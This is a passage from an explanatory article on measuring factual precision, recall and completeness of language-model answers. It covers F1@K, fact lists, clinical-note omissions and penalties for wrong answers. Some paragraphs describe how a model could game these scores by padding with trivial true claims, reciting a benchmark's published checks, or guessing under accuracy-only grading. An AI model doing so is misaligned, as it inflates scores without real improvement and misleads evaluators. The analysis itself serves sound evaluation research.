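B contains 38 more true claims than A, along with 12 false ones. At K = 10, the extra true claims don't raise B's recall, and the false ones still lower its precision. At K = 64, A has less than a sixth of the claims it needs, so its perfect precision hardly helps its score. VeriScore's own targets fall on both sides of the K at which A and B tie. A would win at 11, the target for user conversations, and B would win at any of the targets from 21 upward. Both results are reasonable, since someone who wanted a paragraph would choose A and someone preparing a profile might well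 choose B, but the evaluator has to know which use the score is for.

### Precision in longer answers

Whether a model gains by writing more depends on how reliable its additional claims are. Strong models' later claims are nearly as reliable as their first ones. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. Errors barely clustered, since the correlation between one claim being wrong and the next being wrong was about 0.1, and errors in claims further apart had no detectable link.

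Because precision declines so slowly with length, F1@K mostly measures length until an answer reaches K correct claims. If a 100-word biography makes 12 claims and a 500-word one makes 60, the short one scores 0.60 and the long one 0.95 at K = 26, VeriScore's value for biographies. At K = 10, they score 0.97 and 0.95. Writing too little can therefore lower the score much more than writing five times too much.

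The decline may also depend on a fact's position in the answer, not only on models running out of reliable facts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked models for facts one at a time and then for the same facts together in one long answer. Accuracy was consistently higher for the single questions, and in the long answers it fell steadily from the first requested fact to the fifth. The questions specified which facts to give, so the models could not have started with the ones they knew best. Unless harder facts tended to come later in the questions, position itself seems to matter, at least for these models, most of which got only 30 to 50% of the facts right.

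In a third experiment, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had a model answer 50 questions from supplied documents under three instructions, which asked for one short sentence, gave no guidance on length, or asked for a detailed answer with supporting facts. The short answers had the highest share of claims backed by the documents. After a statistical adjustment for length, the order reversed, with 0.824 for the detailed answers, 0.791 for those with no length guidance and 0.714 for the short ones. The paper attributes the short answers' original advantage to their having fewer claims to check. That can't be the whole explanation, because having fewer claims does not raise the expected share that is right. If every claim has a 90% chance of support, the expected precision is 90% whether an answer contains one claim or twenty. The adjustment is also delicate because the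 instruction largely determined the length, so it has to estimate how one-sentence answers would have scored had they been much longer.

All these comparisons hold the model fixed. Across models, length predicts precision poorly. *Beyond Precision* compared six models on LongFact prompts, where Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's precision was ten points lower (28.6% against 38.6%), and it covered only slightly more of the facts on the reference list (44.4% against 42.6%). But Llama-3.1-8B made only about 30 claims per answer and was also less precise than GPT-4o-mini. A longer answer from one model will usually be a little less precise than a shorter answer from the same model, but this is little help in choosing between two models.

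### A target taken from the models under test

Evaluators usually set K from the outputs of the models they are comparing, so adding a model can change the other models' scores. Amatya and colleagues measured this effect by scoring the same biographies with five values of K, each the median for a different pool of models. In the table, FactGRPO is the training method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

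| Pool that set K | K | Untrained Llama | FactGRPO | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, five of them variants of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| Ten models | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| Nine models | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| Six models | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.043 |
| One model | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

The FAITH variants answer in a few words, so they lowered the median to 5 and raised every score. A reader who compared 0.442 from one paper with 0.331 from another would see a large difference, even though the two sets of answers were identical.

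The ranking held up much better. All six models in the full comparison kept their order on biographies at every K, and on fact-seeking instructions only two nearly equal models changed places. This is limited evidence that rankings are stable, because a change of K reorders answers only when their lengths differ, as with A and B, and five of the six models averaged between 23 and 30 claims per answer. Small differences still depended on K. FactGRPO's one significant gain over the untrained model was 0.017, on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. Adding a second training run of FactGRPO to the pool moved K from 20 to 23, and the gain was no longer significant. Amatya and colleagues went back to the earlier values, 20 for biographies and 19 for instructions, and kept them fixed.

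Fixing K in advance makes scores comparable, but it does not ensure that K is the right value. *Beyond Precision*, which Mohit Iyyer co-wrote, as he did *VERISCORE*, calls such targets "inherently brittle" because the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. That number cannot be determined from the median of model output. Published targets vary widely. Marinescu and colleagues use 32 for biographies and 22 or 23 for two other sets, close to the average number of claims in the answers. FactAlign, another of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, selects its training answers by F1@100, under which answer A would score 0.18. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) uses the median for the model under test and describes F1@K as the accuracy of the top K facts in a response. The formula does not measure that, because every claim in the answer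 counts toward precision and K affects only recall.

An F1@K score at a single K is hard to interpret without precision and recall at K. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports all three, so a reader can tell whether a model improved by making fewer mistakes or by writing more. An evaluator could also publish the score at several values of K, which takes almost no extra work once the grader has labeled the claims.

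### One target for every question

Even a well-chosen median is the wrong target for many of the prompts it is computed from. If a question calls for three facts and a model gives exactly those three, the perfect answer scores 0.25 at K = 21. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favors longer outputs and penalizes short, direct answers if other models add background information. On FreshQA, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 wrote 1.7 sentences per answer with a precision of 68.4%, while Qwen1.5-1.8B wrote 7.1 sentences with a precision of 35.9%. Their F1@K scores were almost the same, 44.9 and 43.9, although K was only 4.

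The remedy is to set a separate target for each prompt. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) has a reference answer for every question and measures both precision and recall against the facts in it. This removes the reward for length, but a true claim counts as unsupported if the reference answer omits it. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) give the model a list of claims to include, so the length of the list is the target. A single K for all biographies can fit badly, since one of their sets of biographies averages 50.5 claims per prompt and another averages 20.1.

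### Which claims count toward the target

F1@K gives every supported claim the same credit, so a serious error can have little effect on the score of an answer with many correct minor facts. If an answer makes 26 claims and only the central one is false, its score at K = 26 is 0.96. Wanner and colleagues tracked precision claim by claim through answers whose key facts they had falsified. Precision was low at the start, where the false claims were, and rose as the answer moved on to other claims. Weighting claims by their importance rank separated the falsified answers from the normal ones, though less clearly than a measure that judged the response as a whole.

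F1@K gives a low score to a response with only one safe sentence, but because it credits all correct claims equally, padding can still raise the score. Twenty-six obvious statements about a person score 1.00 when K = 26 and all of them are correct. So do 26 correct wordings of one fact, unless the extractor or a filter like the one by Jiang and colleagues removes them before the count.

True but irrelevant claims also count toward K. When Amatya and colleagues discarded them, the untrained model's F1@K fell from 0.370 to 0.325 on biographies and from 0.615 to 0.500 on fact-seeking instructions. On the instructions, FactGRPO scored slightly higher than the untrained model with the irrelevant claims included (0.626) and slightly lower without them (0.489), but neither difference was statistically significant.

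## Checking an answer for what it leaves out

F1@K gives credit for reaching a set number of correct claims, whichever claims they are, so a long answer about Geronimo can get full marks without naming his tribe. To catch that omission, an evaluator has to list the facts the answer should contain and check which ones it includes. The answer's completeness is the share of the listed facts that it includes. Most of the difficulty is in making the list.

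### Lists that people write

Evaluators made such lists long before large language models existed. Wanner and colleagues trace the practice in question answering to Ellen Voorhees's report on the 2003 round of TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. Evaluators in that round divided the information that helps answer a question into "nuggets" and labeled each one "vital" or "okay".

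The pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004 for evaluating summaries, has several people summarize the same documents and weights each fact by the number of their summaries that contain it. If four people write summaries, a fact that appears in all four has a weight of 4, and a fact that appears in only one has a weight of 1. A new summary's score is the total weight of its facts divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of facts. The method doesn't require anyone to rate how important a fact is, but it needs several careful writers for every topic.

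In AutoNuggetizer, a more recent system, a language model reads the question and a set of documents, writes the nuggets, labels them vital or okay, and then judges whether an answer supports each one fully, partially or not at all.

### Lists from the source documents

A summary has an obvious source for the list, which is the text it summarizes. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, apply the same idea to any answer that comes with a set of background texts. If $A_{\text{in}}$ is the set of relevant source facts that the answer covers and $A_{\text{out}}$ is the set it misses, completeness is

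$$S = \frac{|A_{\text{in}}|}{|A_{\text{in}}| + |A_{\text{out}}|}$$

They compared three ways for a language model to find the two sets:

- Entailment. The model splits the answer and the texts into claims, drops the source claims that are irrelevant to the question, and judges for each remaining pair whether one claim entails the other. A source fact counts as covered if something in the answer entails it.
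- Questions. The model writes questions about the content, answers them once from the texts and once from the answer, and compares the results.
- Direct. The model sees the question, the texts and the answer together and lists the covered and the missing facts.

With 20 claims in the answer and 50 in the sources, the entailment method needs 4,450 judgments, while the direct method needs one request. Dejl and colleagues checked 50 outputs from each method by hand and found the direct method the most accurate, with 88% of its outputs fully correct, compared with 66% for the question method and 48% for entailment. They attribute entailment's poor result to judging claims without context. However, the direct method depended more on which model ran it, and in long texts it sometimes failed to match a fact that the answer had phrased differently.

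The scores also depend on the method. On 500 questions from Reddit, each with three web pages as background, the model with the most complete answers scored 0.71 with the question method and 0.83 with the direct one, probably because the question method picks up finer details. Any falsehood in the background texts also goes onto the list, so a model can lose points for leaving out misinformation, as Dejl and colleagues acknowledge.

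### Lists from the question or from other answers

Without a source text, an evaluator can start from the question. Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, list subtopics instead of facts. An answer about the health effects of coffee should cover risks as well as benefits, whichever particular risks it mentions. Their system, ICAT, checks each claim against retrieved text, throws out the claims without support, and matches the rest to subtopics. Coverage $C$ is the share of subtopics with at least one supported claim, and a weighted harmonic mean combines it with precision $P$:

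$$\text{ICAT}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary F1 score, and larger values give coverage more weight. One supported claim is enough to cover a subtopic, so a passing mention of poor sleep counts as much as a full account of it.

Samarinas and colleagues tested ICAT on four models' answers to 50 search queries for which TREC had published subtopics. Three crowd workers marked which subtopics each answer covered. When ICAT used TREC's subtopics and Llama-3.1-70B matched the claims to them, its coverage scores correlated with the human ones at 0.42, or at 0.53 if it checked claims by web search. When a model also wrote the subtopics, the correlations dropped to 0.25 and 0.06 respectively. Samarinas and colleagues believe the generated subtopics were more exhaustive than TREC's, so the comparison underrates them. They may be right, but they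 say they did not evaluate those subtopics systematically. They also warn of circularity, because a model may write subtopics that suit answers from models like itself.

In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the Liu behind TriQua) build the list of expected facts from other answers. Their benchmark, FactRBench, has 1,096 prompts. For the 649 that come from real conversations with chatbots, the list consists of every claim from four models' answers that passed a web check. For the 447 questions from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, it consists of facts from highly upvoted human answers. VeriFact itself is the program that extracts and checks the claims. It also looks for "missing facts", but these are relations in a text that an earlier extractor overlooked, not facts that the text leaves out.

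In one example, someone asked why English was not the official language of the United States. Llama-3.1-70B replied that English is the de facto language but has no official status at the federal level. All the claims in the reply were supported, so its precision was 100%, but it left out the reason, and its recall was 34%.

The results also suggest that contributing to the list raises a model's recall. On the chatbot prompts, the four models whose answers supplied the facts have the highest recalls of the twelve tested: GPT-4o (77%), Gemini 1.5 Flash (71%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (69%) and Llama-3.1-405B (68%). On the Reddit questions, where people supplied the facts, the same four rank fifth, first, seventh and ninth respectively. All the Reddit recalls lie between 12% and 18%, so the ranks there depend on small differences, and strong models might have led the chatbot prompts anyway. Liu and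 colleagues mark the four scores as possibly inflated.

### Lists from retrieved pages

*Beyond Precision*, by Nazanin Jafari, James Allan and Mohit Iyyer, avoids this problem by building the list from retrieved pages, without using any model's answer:

1. The system retrieves the best-matching pages for the prompt, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for LongFact.
2. A language model goes through the pages passage by passage and writes out short facts that make sense on their own.
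3. A clustering step groups duplicates and near-duplicates and keeps one fact from each group.
4. A language model rates each fact $k$ from 1 to 5 for relevance $r_k$, meaning how directly it helps answer the prompt, and for salience $s_k$, meaning how central it is to the topic.
5. The system rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that the evaluator chooses, into an importance score:
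$$w_k = \alpha\,\frac{r_k-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s_k-1}{4}$$
It ranks the facts by this score and keeps either a fixed number or all those above a threshold.
6. A judge decides whether the answer's claims state or imply each fact. A fact that merely fits with what the answer says does not count as covered.

Weighted recall is the covered facts' share of the total importance:

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

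where $c_k$ is 1 if the answer covers fact $k$ and 0 if it does not.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies of the 183 people from the FActScore study, on 200 LongFact prompts, and on 200 prompts from LongForm, a set of instructions that a language model wrote to fit existing documents. Each cell below gives the F1 score in percent, followed by precision and recall in brackets. These scores weight all facts equally.

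| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 (8.0 / 5.0) | 28.2 (35.9 / 30.3) | 5.3 (22.7 / 5.3) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.3 (14.0 / 9.9) | 27.4 (34.4 / 31.8) | 8.9 (27.7 / 8.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0 (6.3 / 3.0) | 30.7 (36.5 / 34.7) | 4.2 (20.1 / 4.4) |
| Mistral-7B | 4.8 (9.9 / 4.8) | 32.2 (35.5 / 37.9) | 6.0 (20.7 / 6.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2 (13.3 / 9.1) | 36.8 (38.6 / 42.6) | 8.6 (33.4 / 7.2) |
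| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 9.4 (14.1 / 10.9) | 30.4 (28.6 / 44.4) | 8.2 (24.5 / 8.3) |

The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for LongForm and, less clearly, for biographies, but on LongFact three of the six models have higher recall than precision. (The running text also credits GPT-4o-mini with an F1 of 44.4 on LongFact, which is actually Gemini's recall.)

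The precision scores for biographies should not be taken literally. They would mean that at least 85% of what every model wrote was false, whereas Amatya and colleagues, using VeriScore's Google searches, measured a precision of 35% for the same Llama-3.1-8B on biographies. In all three datasets, most claims were labelled "not supported", meaning that the retrieved pages neither confirmed nor contradicted them. The lists averaged only 11.4 facts per person, while the models made about 28 to 38 claims each, so the pages probably did not cover much of what the models wrote.

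The factuality scores depended heavily on the source of evidence. ICAT counted 34% of GPT-4's claims as factual when it searched a collection of web pages from 2009, and 75% when it searched the live web.

The lists may also explain part of the low recall. The prompt for extracting facts tells the model to avoid general statements and to choose facts that offer "new insights or something unusual about the topic". A sensible short biography would leave out many such facts.

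### When the prompt supplies the list

The list is exact when the prompt supplies the claims. He and colleagues give the model a set of claims and ask it to write a text that contains all of them and nothing else. Recall is the share of the supplied claims that appear in the reply, and precision is the share of the reply's claims that match a supplied one. A low score therefore can't result from gaps in the model's knowledge, an arbitrary list or a failed search, although the programs that extract and match the claims can still make mistakes.

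GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 90.5% over six such tasks, but only 28% of its replies were perfect. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 69.1%, with 4% of its replies perfect. After training for the task, it reached 91.0%, about level with GPT-4o. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may well do better.

The score measures how closely an answer follows the list, even when the list is false. One task swaps the names in its biographies, so a prompt might ask for a biography of Oscar Wilde that describes him as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0% on this task because it consistently refused to write false statements.

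A model can also get a perfect score by copying the claims it is supplied. He et al. tested this with a baseline that pastes those claims together, so its replies always satisfy the list. A separate grader rated how well replies followed the instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. The pasted claims averaged 2.0, and Llama-3.1-8B's own replies averaged 3.8.

### Weighting facts by importance

Weighting facts equally can rank two summaries in the opposite order from weighting them by importance. Suppose the list for a patient's hospital stay has six facts, and a judge rates each one for relevance and salience. The weights come from the formula in *Beyond Precision* with $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

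| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had pneumonia | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | yes | yes |
| Is allergic to penicillin | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | yes | no |
| Went home with doxycycline | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | yes | no |
| Lives alone | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | no | yes |
| Works as a teacher | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | no | yes |
| Had chickenpox as a child | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | no | yes |

With equal weights, B scores higher because it covers four of the six facts (0.67) and A covers three (0.50). With importance weights, A scores higher, at 5.75 / 6.75 = 0.85 compared with 3.00 / 6.75 = 0.44 for B. Most doctors would agree with the second ranking, since B leaves out the allergy.

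The ranking depends on who rates the facts. To a social worker arranging care at home, it may matter most that the patient lives alone. If she rated that fact 5 and 5 and the first three facts 3 and 3, A would score 0.55 and B would score 0.64.

Importance weights help to detect a missing key fact. Wanner and colleagues ran AutoNuggetizer on the answers from which they had deleted the most important piece of information, a deletion that had barely changed the FActScore results. On questions with a single answer, the deletion lowered recall of all nuggets from 28% to 19%, and recall of the vital ones from 52% to 27%. On open-ended requests, vital recall fell less, from 41% to 30%.

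Open-ended requests are harder to check because it is not clear which facts are vital. As Wanner and colleagues point out, nobody has established whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography. For an average open-ended request, the model labeled about 10 of the 24 nuggets vital, and 87% of the unaltered answers lacked at least one of them. Deleting the key fact raised that figure only to 91%, so a pass-or-fail test on vital facts would reject about nine in ten answers whether or not the key fact had been deleted.

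Models also disagree about importance. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade how serious it would be to leave various details out of a clinical note. The models agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two graders using a written rubric reached 0.66, though they were a different pair of models and graded a larger set of details. Two clinicians who applied the rubric to separate samples matched the existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. A rubric makes importance ratings more repeatable, but whoever writes it still decides what counts as important.

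The two ratings in *Beyond Precision* overlap more than you would expect from their names, because the prompt defines salience as how important a fact is for answering the query. Jafari and colleagues reported recall for the top-ranked fact, the top five and the full list, and concluded that models cover a few highly important facts more reliably than the whole list. They did not publish a comparison of models by weighted recall.

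### Whether graders notice a missing fact

Omissions are most dangerous when the reader relies on a summary and never sees the original. Doctors now use AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. In their own study of three commercial scribes, 31% of 565 notes had at least one confirmed failure, and the most common failures were missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

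The usual automatic check is to give a second model the transcript and the note and ask it to flag problems. To test this on omissions, Fox and colleagues prepared notes, checked them against the transcripts, and made 500 copies with one error each. Of these, 298 left out a fact and 202 added or altered something. They then tested whether eight versions of the grader scored the flawed copy below the clean one, where guessing would give 0.5. The graders reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. When given a single note, as they would be in practice, none flagged incomplete notes reliably more often than clean ones.

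Physicians in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness seems to be specific to models. It also appears outside medicine. In AbsenceBench, a 2025 benchmark that Fox and colleagues describe, models saw an original document and an edited one side by side. They identified insertions with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, but their scores were an average of 57% lower for deletions.

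Fox and colleagues reason that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to examine, because an omission leaves no text. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and automatic prompt optimization changed how often the graders flagged notes but did not make them useful. The graders did better when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, though they still missed most incomplete notes. Checking each fact separately caught 24.6% of the incomplete notes and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that asked for the same procedure caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

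The success of the direct method that Dejl and colleagues tested is consistent with this, because they also prompt the model to list the covered and missing facts.

Even creating an omission is surprisingly hard. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the team's checks. Neither method worked when a full restatement of the fact remained elsewhere in the note, though such a note is arguably not missing the fact.

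Notes written by clinicians may be an unreliable source for the list, even though they seem the natural one. Fox and colleagues audited 98 of them from two public datasets and found material discrepancies with the transcript in every one, averaging 10.7 per note in the first dataset and 7.1 in the second. More than half of the discrepancies in the first dataset were missing facts.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) trains a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use, to predict which sentences of a patient's record they would include. It then flags any sentence that scores high but is not covered by a language model's summary. It predicted the clinicians' choices better than a prompted language model did, and checking a summary costs 3 to 13 cents. But if clinicians routinely leave something out, OmitEHR will learn to give it a low score, even if it matters.

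### Questions with many good answers

A fixed list works badly for a question such as which dishes use a certain ingredient, because two answers can name different dishes and be equally good. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, from Meta, instead uses what it calls a flexible list. If seven dishes are acceptable, the most important check is that the answer names at least two of them. Each dish is also a minor check, so naming more of them raises the score a little. For a process, another check is that the steps are in the right order.

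Meta's benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, and 86% of the questions need a flexible list. Each question has an average of 15 checks in three tiers of importance, which contribute 60%, 30% and 10% of the score. Contradicting a fact lowers the score more than leaving it out. In a tier with ten checks, an answer that meets six and misses four scores 0.60, while one that meets six and contradicts four scores −0.14.

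Of the 14 models tested in August 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%. It missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.1%; it contradicted fewer checks (2.6%) but missed more (39%). For every model, omissions were far more common than contradictions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and the checks, which human annotators then revised. Meta had two other models grade all the answers, and Gemini stayed in first place, so it probably didn't win by grading itself generously. But all three graders used the same checks, so their agreement can't show whether Gemini has an advantage from having drafted the list of what a complete answer should include.

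### Incomplete and known lists

No list of facts is complete, and the missing facts can make measured recall too high or too low. The answer from the first section covers 10 of 25 listed facts, for a recall of 0.40. If the list should have had five more facts, the true recall is 0.33 if the answer contains none of them and 0.50 if it contains all five. Thorough answers lose the most, because they get no credit for facts the list omits.

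A list does limit what a model can gain by padding. Adding 20 obvious truths to that answer's 20 claims would raise its precision from 0.80 to 0.90, but its F1 only from 0.53 to 0.55. No amount of padding could raise F1 above $2R/(1+R)$, where $R$ is the recall, and in this case that limit is 0.57.

To score higher than that, a model has to cover more of the list. If it knows or can guess what is on the list, it can do this without understanding the subject any better. Meta has published GAMUT's checks, for instance, so a developer could train a model to recite them. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping some lists private, but a model with web access could still paraphrase the top search results, which are likely to be the pages a retrieval-based list comes from. Recall alone cannot distinguish a complete answer from a collection of facts, so the evaluator also needs a separate rating of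 how well the reply serves the request, like the one that exposed the pasted claims.

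## Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

On a short question, a model's main decision is whether to answer or decline, and an evaluator can influence that decision by deducting marks for wrong answers. Accuracy and net score belong to a family of scores that differ only in the size of this penalty, which is zero for accuracy and one mark for net score.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 mark, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns an average of

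$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is more than the 0 for abstaining whenever

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The model should therefore answer if its chance of being correct is above the threshold $t$. An evaluator can also choose the threshold first and then set the penalty to $L = t/(1-t)$. The last two columns of the table show the average mark for an answer with a 60% or an 80% chance of being correct.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | 60% chance | 80% chance |
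|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The penalty grows quickly near the top, since a threshold of 0.99 needs a penalty of 99. (The 2025 preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 sets the threshold at 0.67.)

An evaluator can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstentions instead of deducting marks for errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of that preprint published in *Nature*, gives 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting $t$ from each mark and dividing by $1-t$ turns these into 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$, which is $-L$. Every model's average changes by the same formula, so the ranking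 stays the same.

Model A from the first section got 50 questions right and 40 wrong and declined 10, while model B got 40 right and 10 wrong and declined 50. With a penalty of 3 marks for each wrong answer, A scores −70 and B scores 10. With 0.75 marks for each abstention and no penalty, A scores 57.5 and B scores 77.5. A's score looks much better under the second scheme, but under both schemes A scores lower than a model that declined every question, which would get 0 under the first and 75 under the second. Kalai and colleagues prefer giving credit for abstentions because the incentive is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

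### Chow's rule and negative marking

Kalai and colleagues cite C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition as a classic source for the idea. A machine that reads handwritten characters, for example, can reject a doubtful one and leave it to a person. Chow's rule is to reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. If a rejection is a quarter as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.75, the same as for $L = 3$. Raising the threshold reduces errors and increases rejections.

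Exams apply the same principle through negative marking. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests. The penalties are usually small because they are meant to cancel the gain from blind guessing. The old SAT deducted a quarter of a mark for a wrong answer to a question with five choices, which sets the threshold at 0.2, the chance of guessing correctly at random. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 instead award points for blanks. A correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and an error 0, so the threshold is 0.25.

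Under the SAT rule, a student who could rule out one of the five choices should have guessed, because a one-in-four chance of being right is above the threshold. Many test-takers are more cautious. In 2014 the economist Katherine Baldiga published an experiment with practice questions from SAT history tests. When there was no penalty for wrong answers, everyone answered every question. With a small penalty, women skipped more questions than men, although they knew the material equally well, and people who skipped questions scored lower than others with the same knowledge. A penalized score measures both knowledge and willingness to guess, whether the test-taker is a person or a model.

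### Why guessing pays under right-or-wrong grading

When $L = 0$, the threshold is zero and any chance of being right justifies an answer. The proof by Kalai and colleagues assumes that a grader gives 1 to correct responses and 0 to all others, including abstentions, and that at least one of a finite number of possible responses is correct. Even if the model doesn't know which one, the probabilities it assigns to the responses being correct must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero. Giving that response scores more on average than abstaining, which always scores zero. OpenAI's post announcing *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the example of a birthday the model doesn't know. A guess of "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring the mark, which is better than the zero chance from answering "I don't know".

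The proof shows which strategy earns the highest score, but it does not show that models follow that strategy. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize for scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a model that guesses has an advantage throughout development. A method that reduces errors can look like a step backward because it also lowers accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the answers disagreed, both errors and accuracy fell.

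To find out how common this kind of grading is, they reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, as the leaderboards stood in mid-2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know":

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR score multiple-choice answers, and BIG-Bench Hard mixes multiple choice with exact matching.
- MATH and Omni-MATH compare the answer to a mathematical problem with a reference.
- Humanity's Last Exam uses both multiple choice and reference answers.
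- IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions, such as avoiding commas.
- SWE-bench runs tests on a software patch.

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with false statements.

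Most of these benchmarks test reasoning, programming or following instructions, and it makes little sense to decline a request to write a summary without commas. The review is therefore better evidence about what leaderboards reward in general than about how evaluators score factual recall. Kalai and colleagues also use it this way, arguing that a separate hallucination test, however good, has little influence if the main benchmarks all reward guessing.

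Even a small penalty can reverse the ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but its 2 extra correct answers per 100 questions come with 49 extra errors, so any penalty above 2/49 (about 0.04) marks per wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

### Whether grading sustains hallucination

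Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better scoring cannot fix hallucination because its cause is the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. On their account, a transformer always computes a next token, so it cannot withhold output, and its token probabilities reflect patterns in text, not knowledge of the world. "I don't know" is another phrase that a model learns to produce in certain contexts. They conclude that only an external check can eliminate hallucination. Their check, the Licensing Oracle, compares each claim with a structured body of facts and forces an abstention if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

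*Why Language Models Hallucinate* disputes earlier claims that hallucination is inevitable. A system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. This is a weak answer to an argument about transformers, because that system isn't a transformer. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, went further in a talk on the paper, saying that in principle nothing prevents the later stages of training from reducing hallucination to zero.

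In the SimpleQA paper, Wei and colleagues asked models each question 100 times and found that the more often an answer recurred, the more likely it was to be correct. For OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. Whether or not this counts as knowledge, a model or its developer can use it to decide when to decline. The information is imperfect, and models consistently overstated their confidence when they gave it as a percentage.

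Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that benchmarks may reduce some hallucinations, and an evaluator needs no stronger claim. The case for their remedy, a checker that turns wrong answers into abstentions, also depends on the scoring. The checker leaves accuracy unchanged if it blocks only wrong answers and lowers it if it sometimes blocks a correct one, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to install it.

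*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the middle position that some hallucination is unavoidable and evaluation practices amplify it. This seems the most plausible view, but the size of the amplification is unknown. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists, but they did not measure its effect by training models under different scoring rules. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that even the effect of training on human feedback remains debated.

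In the 2025 Live Science article *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the AI researcher Wei Xing accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but expects them to spoil the product for users. He argues that people want confident answers to any question and that working out how certain a model is takes extra computation, so business incentives favor guessing regardless of what the benchmarks reward. These incentives may explain why a company would be slow to change its models, but they don't make accuracy a better measure of truthfulness. Xing's argument is still a reason not to assume that every user wants a high penalty for wrong answers.

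### SimpleQA and its F-score

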